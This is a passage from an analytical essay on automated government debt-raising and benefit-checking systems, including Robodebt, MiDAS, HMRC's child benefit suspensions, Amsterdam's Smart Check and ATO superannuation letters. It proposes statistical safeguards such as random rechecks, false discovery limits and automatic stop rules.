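Amato's success depended on a good deal of luck. She had free lawyers, and the government had already avoided a ruling in Madeleine Masterton's case by dropping her debt. By the time Amato won, the scheme had been running for more than four years. The second class action settlement also depended on documents made public by a royal commission, which individual claimants have no power to order.

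A better objection is that systemic oversight failed too. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the whole scheme in 2017, but the Department of Social Services misled it. A new auditor that relied on departments to describe their own systems could be misled in the same way. It would need the power to sample cases and calculate the correct debts itself.

People would need appeals even with a good auditor. Ms H needed an official to look at her file, because checking the averaging formula would not have revealed that her former employer had given the wrong dates.

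A department should not have to rewrite its policy whenever it loses a case, because tribunal members can disagree or make mistakes. Murphy suggested a reasonable middle course in which DHS should have either followed the tribunal's decisions or appealed against them so that a court could settle the question. A law could require a department to make that choice within a fixed time after losing several cases on the same point. Under such a law, DHS would have had to defend averaging in court in 2017 or stop using it.

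## Tests and checks that catch such errors, and how newer systems have used them

A law that made DHS either appeal rulings against it or accept them would have applied only after DHS had billed people and lost several cases. A few simple checks could have shown DHS the problem with averaging much sooner. It ran one of them in 2014, before the scheme began, and ignored the result.

### Before a system makes real decisions

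The check that takes the least work is to run the new method on old cases with known answers. DHS did this when it compared averaged debts with debts that staff had worked out by hand. Michigan could have run its logic trees on claims that examiners had already decided. The computer would probably have found fraud where examiners had found mistakes, although managers who thought their staff too lenient might have blamed the staff. The Dutch tax authority would have learned little about its repayment rule this way, because its officials had decided cases under the same rule since 2009, but it could have seen that its risk model gave foreigners higher scores. The check takes perhaps a few weeks of staff time. Its main weakness is that old cases may be unusual. DHS's were the riskiest discrepancies, so a method could do well on them and badly on everyone else.

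An agency can also run the new system on current cases without issuing its decisions, while staff continue to decide them the old way. In such a trial, when somebody ignored a letter, a DHS officer would have obtained the payroll records and compared them with the bill the system had calculated. Michigan would have found that MiDAS was accusing people whose letters had come back undelivered. Dutch managers would have seen one missing receipt produce a debt of thousands of euros, though they had chosen that rule and might not have objected. This check is expensive because the agency pays for two processes at once and has to wait for its savings. DHS started its first full phase about three months after cabinet's spending committee approved the plan, which left no time for such a trial.

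Before launch, the agency should also set a maximum false discovery rate. If a false accusation is four times as bad as a correct one is good, as in the earlier example, accusations do more harm than good once over 20% of them are wrong. A limit is useful only if somebody measures the rate, but it would have made it harder for DHS and Michigan to dismiss their bad results. It would not have helped Dutch parents much, because their debts were correct under the law as the court then read it. To stay under the limit, the agency has to drop its weaker accusations, including some true ones.

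An overall limit on the share of wrong accusations can hide a badly treated group. Suppose an agency accuses 9,000 people who replied to its letter and 1,000 who didn't, and is wrong about 2% of the first group and 60% of the second. Then 780 of the 10,000 accusations are wrong, or 7.8%, which sounds tolerable. The agency therefore needs a separate limit for people who never replied.

Requiring positive evidence before raising a debt would probably have prevented the most harm. DHS would have needed payslips, payroll records or proof of steady pay. Michigan would have needed weekly wages and, for a fraud finding, evidence that the person knowingly gave false information. The Dutch authority would have had to ask the childminder what a parent had paid before treating a lost receipt as an unpaid bill. This would have protected the mother in the earlier example, but not a parent who had paid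 nothing. Gathering this evidence takes officers' time, and some people who owe money will keep it because nobody can find the records.

### After launch

Once decisions are going out, staff can recheck a random sample of them. Michigan's first review overturned 93% of the automated fraud findings it covered. If 93% of accusations are false, a random sample of 20 will contain on average:

20 × 0.93 = 18.6

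So about 19 of the 20 findings would be false. The chance of at least 15 being false is over 99%, and the chance of ten or fewer is less than one in a million. One officer spending a full working day on each case could have finished in a month, while MiDAS issued automatic findings for 22 months.

A small sample of cases can reveal a very high error rate, but it can't show that a system is safe. If an agency checks 20 cases and finds no errors, the system's true error rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1%, the agency would need to find no errors in about 300 cases.

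The people rechecking cases also need better evidence than the computer had, or they will repeat its mistakes, as Michigan's investigators often did. For Robodebt, the checkers would have needed payroll records even for people who never answered. Rechecking Dutch cases against the law would have found little wrong with the repayment rule, but if the checkers had also noted how much money each parent had failed to account for, they would have seen debts of €9,600 arising from gaps of €500.

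The last check is to stop the system automatically when reversals of its decisions exceed a limit. Almost any limit would have stopped Robodebt during its 2015 pilot, when review officers altered seven of the first eight decisions. It would also have stopped MiDAS, because judges rarely upheld its fraud findings. The Dutch scheme would have continued, because the Council of State kept ruling for the tax authority.

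Appeals are too few and too unrepresentative to rely on alone, so it is better to apply the limit to the random sample too. Suppose an agency rechecks 20 decisions a month and stops the system if five or more are wrong. A system that is wrong half the time has a 99% chance of being stopped in the first month. One that is wrong 10% of the time, which the agency might accept, has only a 4% chance of being stopped in any given month but about a 41% chance of being stopped at least once in a year, so needless pauses are a real drawback. The rule has to be automatic because managers with a savings target will usually find a reason to continue, and somebody outside the programme should decide when to restart.

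### Britain's child benefit suspensions

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. A parent can claim for a newborn and have no further contact with HMRC until the child is 16, so HMRC often doesn't learn that a family has moved abroad. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC tried to find these families using travel records from the Home Office, the interior ministry.

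In a pilot from March to December 2024, the Home Office compared a random sample of 200,000 claimants with airline data and returned the names of those who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. It warned that the data alone could not establish where somebody lived, partly because they include people who cancelled a trip at the last minute. Experienced tax staff therefore checked payroll records and dropped anyone who still appeared to have a job in Britain. They immediately suspended payments to the others and asked them for proof of residence.

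When the authority expanded the scheme in August 2025, it stopped doing this payroll check first and moved it to the end of the process, after the suspension. It had planned to use staff with compliance experience, but they were not available in time, and it thought the check was too complicated for the temporary workers it used instead. A minister said in a written answer that the purpose was to streamline the process (UK Parliament, 2025). Operations, analysis and policy staff had made the decision at a workshop in May, without a formal assessment of the risks.

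Parents who had travelled to other European countries now received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. The Home Office also searched five years of travel instead of one. Nobody had planned this change, and the tax authority noticed it only after the rollout had begun.

| | Pilot | First rollout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by payroll check before suspension | 527 | 0 |
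| Suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Suspended, then cleared by payroll check | 0 | 5,327 |
| Suspended, then confirmed eligible | 1,411 | 8,829 |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Still open in April 2026 | 0 | 628 |
| Share of suspended claimants later cleared | 39% | 59% |

The missing payroll check accounts for only part of the damage. If the authority had cleared the 5,327 people first, it would still have suspended 18,467, and at least 48% of those were eligible. Some had flown out and come home by ferry or train, which the airline data did not cover. People in Northern Ireland could fly out and return through Ireland, crossing the land border. Even the pilot, which the authority considered a great success, had stopped payments to 1,411 eligible claimants.

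These percentages are uncertain in both directions. After the problems emerged, the authority let parents confirm by phone that they lived in Britain without sending documents, so it may have cleared some who did not qualify. It also ended the payments of people who never replied and counted them as ineligible. Not replying is better evidence of ineligibility here than it was under Robodebt, because someone who has emigrated will probably miss a letter to their British address, but someone who has only moved across town will probably miss it too.

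The pilot tested the original process well, but the authority then removed the payroll check and needed to test again. It opened about 1,500 enquiries in the first five weeks, before scaling up in mid-September. If those cases resembled the later ones, a payroll search on 20 of them chosen at random would have found about four people with British jobs, and the chance of finding none would have been under 1%.

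There was no automatic stop either. The tax authority realised around mid-October that it had to act, yet in the week beginning 20 October it opened 5,240 new enquiries, the most of any week. The number of complaints about child benefit checks had not risen, which shows that complaints can be a poor warning sign. Phone calls were a better one, rising from 4% of open cases in mid-September to 13% two weeks later.

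Staff decided on each suspension, and the authority told the auditors that it had not automated the decisions. As in the Dutch case, human review did not help much when the official lacked the evidence that would have cleared the person. *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*, published by The Detail, which revealed the suspensions with the Guardian, quotes a critic who said families had been "forced to prove their innocence".

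The authority reacted far faster than DHS. It stopped opening enquiries at the end of October, brought back a simpler payroll check, and by mid-November had restored 5,327 payments without waiting for the parents to send anything. By the end of December it had settled 93% of the cases in which people turned out to be eligible. By April it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation.

It restarted in March 2026, now running the payroll check first and also using sea and rail records. Parents now have a month to answer before the authority suspends anything. At first, a separate team checked every case, and the authority opened no more than 50 new enquiries a week, a limit it later raised to 100. It had originally planned to find about 75,000 ineligible claims over five years. Even if 61% of enquiries find one, as in the pilot, the authority would need to open roughly 500 a week to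 reach that total, so it will have to decide how many of the extra checks it can keep.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid a second Dutch scandal by building fairness into its Smart Check model from the start. The model scored new applications for social assistance, the basic benefit for people without other means, and flagged those that needed a closer look. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register on Overheid.nl, the city trained the model on past cases, using 15 pieces of information, and an employee examined each flagged application. The city also tested the model for bias by age, country of birth, nationality and other characteristics, and listed equal treatment among the model's advantages.

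According to a project page from the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the model was biased in early tests, so the city revised it. The city then tried it on real applications, found that some biases remained, including one against women, and abandoned it. MIT Technology Review, which investigated the project with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, reports that the system was neither fair nor effective in the pilot.

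The bias seems to have changed direction. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a post on a futurist's blog and not a strong source, says that the first version wrongly singled out migrants and men, while the later one singled out Dutch nationals and women. The city had given some past cases more weight in training to correct the original bias. Such a correction is fitted to old data, so it may not work on new applicants.

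Fairness is also hard to define. Suppose a model checks 1,000 applications from each of two groups, and 10% of the first group's and 20% of the second's contain a serious error. The model catches half of the errors in each group and wrongly flags 10% of the correct applications, so by that standard it treats the groups identically. But in the first group it flags 50 applications correctly and 90 wrongly, so 64% of its flags are wrong. In the second it flags 100 correctly and 80 wrongly, so 44% are wrong. Making these percentages equal while still catching half of the errors in each group would mean wrongly flagging different shares of the correct applications in each group, so a city has to choose which inequality it considers worse.

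Amsterdam ran a live trial of Smart Check, got a bad result and stopped, so I would not call the case a failure of testing. DHS should have done the same after 2014. The city lost the time and money it had put into the model. Applicants the model wrongly selected faced an investigation, but not an automatic debt.

### Machine learning and data matching in Australia

Services Australia, the successor to DHS, has described how it could use machine learning to deal with fraud and debt. According to iTnews' *Services Australia describes fraud, debt-related machine learning use cases*, these were a "long, long way" from being ready for real use.

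The more active Australian dispute in 2026 concerns employers. They must pay a minimum amount into each worker's pension, called superannuation, and owe the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) a charge if they pay late or too little. The ATO compares payroll reports with pension fund records and writes to employers who seem to be behind on payments. Tse (2026), in *ATO faces the music over alleged incorrect SGC data saga*, reports that a restructuring specialist had more than 30 examples of letters threatening business owners with a possible audit unless they paid or proved the data wrong.

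The records can disagree for innocent reasons. *How we match data for super guarantee* mentions late or incomplete reports, workers the ATO cannot identify, and payments sent through an intermediary under a different business number. DHS had similar trouble with employers' names.

Jeremy Hirschhorn, a senior official at the Australian Taxation Office (ATO), told a Senate committee that the office had used what people would now call AI for decades, but that this was separate from its data matching. The ATO also said it does not use AI to make compliance decisions or determine what a taxpayer owes (Santhebennur, 2026, *ATO denies using AI for taxpayer obligations*). Neither statement rules out a comparison with Robodebt, which did not use AI either. The comparison depends on how often the letters are wrong and what happens to an employer who can't prove that a letter is wrong.

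Tse (2026) reports in *ATO claps back at 'Robodebt' allegations* that the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) disputed the comparison with Robodebt and pointed to the billions of dollars in liabilities it had identified. Treasurer Jim Chalmers confirmed on 17 November that the ATO had paused the letters while it improved its processes.

The ATO's *Super guarantee annual employer compliance results* (2026) estimates that employers left $7.25 billion of superannuation unpaid in 2023-24. In 2025-26 the ATO sent 97,830 "prompts", its term for notices telling employers that they have missed a deadline or paid the wrong amount. The prompts led to $467.3 million in charges, and 12,050 audits and reviews led to a further $700.4 million. But the results give no error rate for the prompts. If 5% were mistaken, nearly 4,900 employers would have received one in error. Any charge that an employer paid just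 to avoid an audit would also count as a success.

The comparison with Robodebt is fair on the burden of proof but weaker on the consequences, because the letters threaten an audit and do not yet impose a debt. A business that is still paying staff should also find its payroll records more easily than a former student could find payslips from six years before. Rechecking a few hundred randomly chosen letters would settle much of the argument.

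The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) has not been good at noticing when its letters confuse people. The Tax Ombudsman's *Letters from the ATO* (2025) found that only 41% of them had any measure of whether they worked. The office had software that could detect confusion in phone calls, but did not regularly use it to find the letters responsible. The office will soon have many more discrepancies to deal with, because a new regime called Payday Super began in July 2026. *ATO clarifies compliance approach for incoming Payday Super regime* (Brownlee, 2026) reports that a deputy commissioner promised before the regime began that the office would not act on every mismatch.

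### The case for automated checks

Governments have good reasons to keep matching data. Overpaid child benefit cost Britain an estimated £270 million in 2024-25, or 2% of spending on it. The usual alternative is to check with every claimant, and the British authority considered asking all of them to reconfirm regularly that they qualified. If this took each of 6.9 million families ten minutes a year, the total would be 1.15 million hours. Some eligible parents would also lose money because they missed the form. Using travel records, the authority expected to inconvenience fewer than 1% of families, though it would inconvenience each of them much more than a form would.

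People are not a reliable standard either. Michigan's investigators took part in many of the fraud findings that the agency later overturned, and British officials' own mistakes cause some overpayments. A computer at least applies the same rule to everyone, so an auditor who finds an error can identify everyone it affected.

Data can also show that people are owed money or have done nothing wrong. The Australian tax office paid $1.13 billion in recovered superannuation into the funds of about 909,000 workers in 2025-26, an average of over $1,200 each. Many of them would have struggled to discover the shortfall or recover the money from their employer. In Britain, checks against payroll records cleared thousands of parents in a few weeks. DHS could have similarly used its own files to clear Ms H.

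The case for trying to cut losses with automated systems is much stronger than the evidence that they can do so without many false accusations. The British pilot provides the best evidence. It prevented an estimated £15 million in wrong payments, and the National Audit Office reports that 61% of its enquiries found an ineligible claim, against 50% for the authority's other child benefit checks and about 40% for its former checks on tax credits. For every 100 ineligible claims it found, the pilot also affected about 63 eligible claimants, compared with 100 and 150 for the older methods. The pilot was better at selecting whom to ask, but its rate of harm was not low, because the authority stopped paying those 63 people before asking them anything.

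Even the flawed rollout saved an estimated £60 million, less than half of the £128 million the authority had expected for the year. The authority forecast a return of £14 for every £1 it spent, but this includes only its own costs, not those of the families whose benefits it wrongly suspended. Britain's model for Universal Credit advances, described earlier, has a more promising design because a high score leads only to a caseworker's review, though it also selected some groups too often.
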